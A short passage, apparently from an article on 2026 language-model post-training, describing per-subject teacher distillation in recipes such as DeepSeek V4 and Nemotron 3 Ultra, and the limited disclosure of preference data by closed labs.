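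In several of the 2026 recipes reviewed, including those for DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, developers train a separate teacher for each subject. A single student then writes its own responses and learns to match the relevant teacher's probabilities, word by word. The developers still trust a source instead of judging each response, but they no longer need a rejected response or a preference label.

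Developers of closed models publish little about their preference data, so outsiders can't tell how many rank responses by source. In the same conversation, Timbers suggested that the largest labs may not need to rank bigger models' responses above smaller models'. Lambert replied that they might be doing so without disclosing it.
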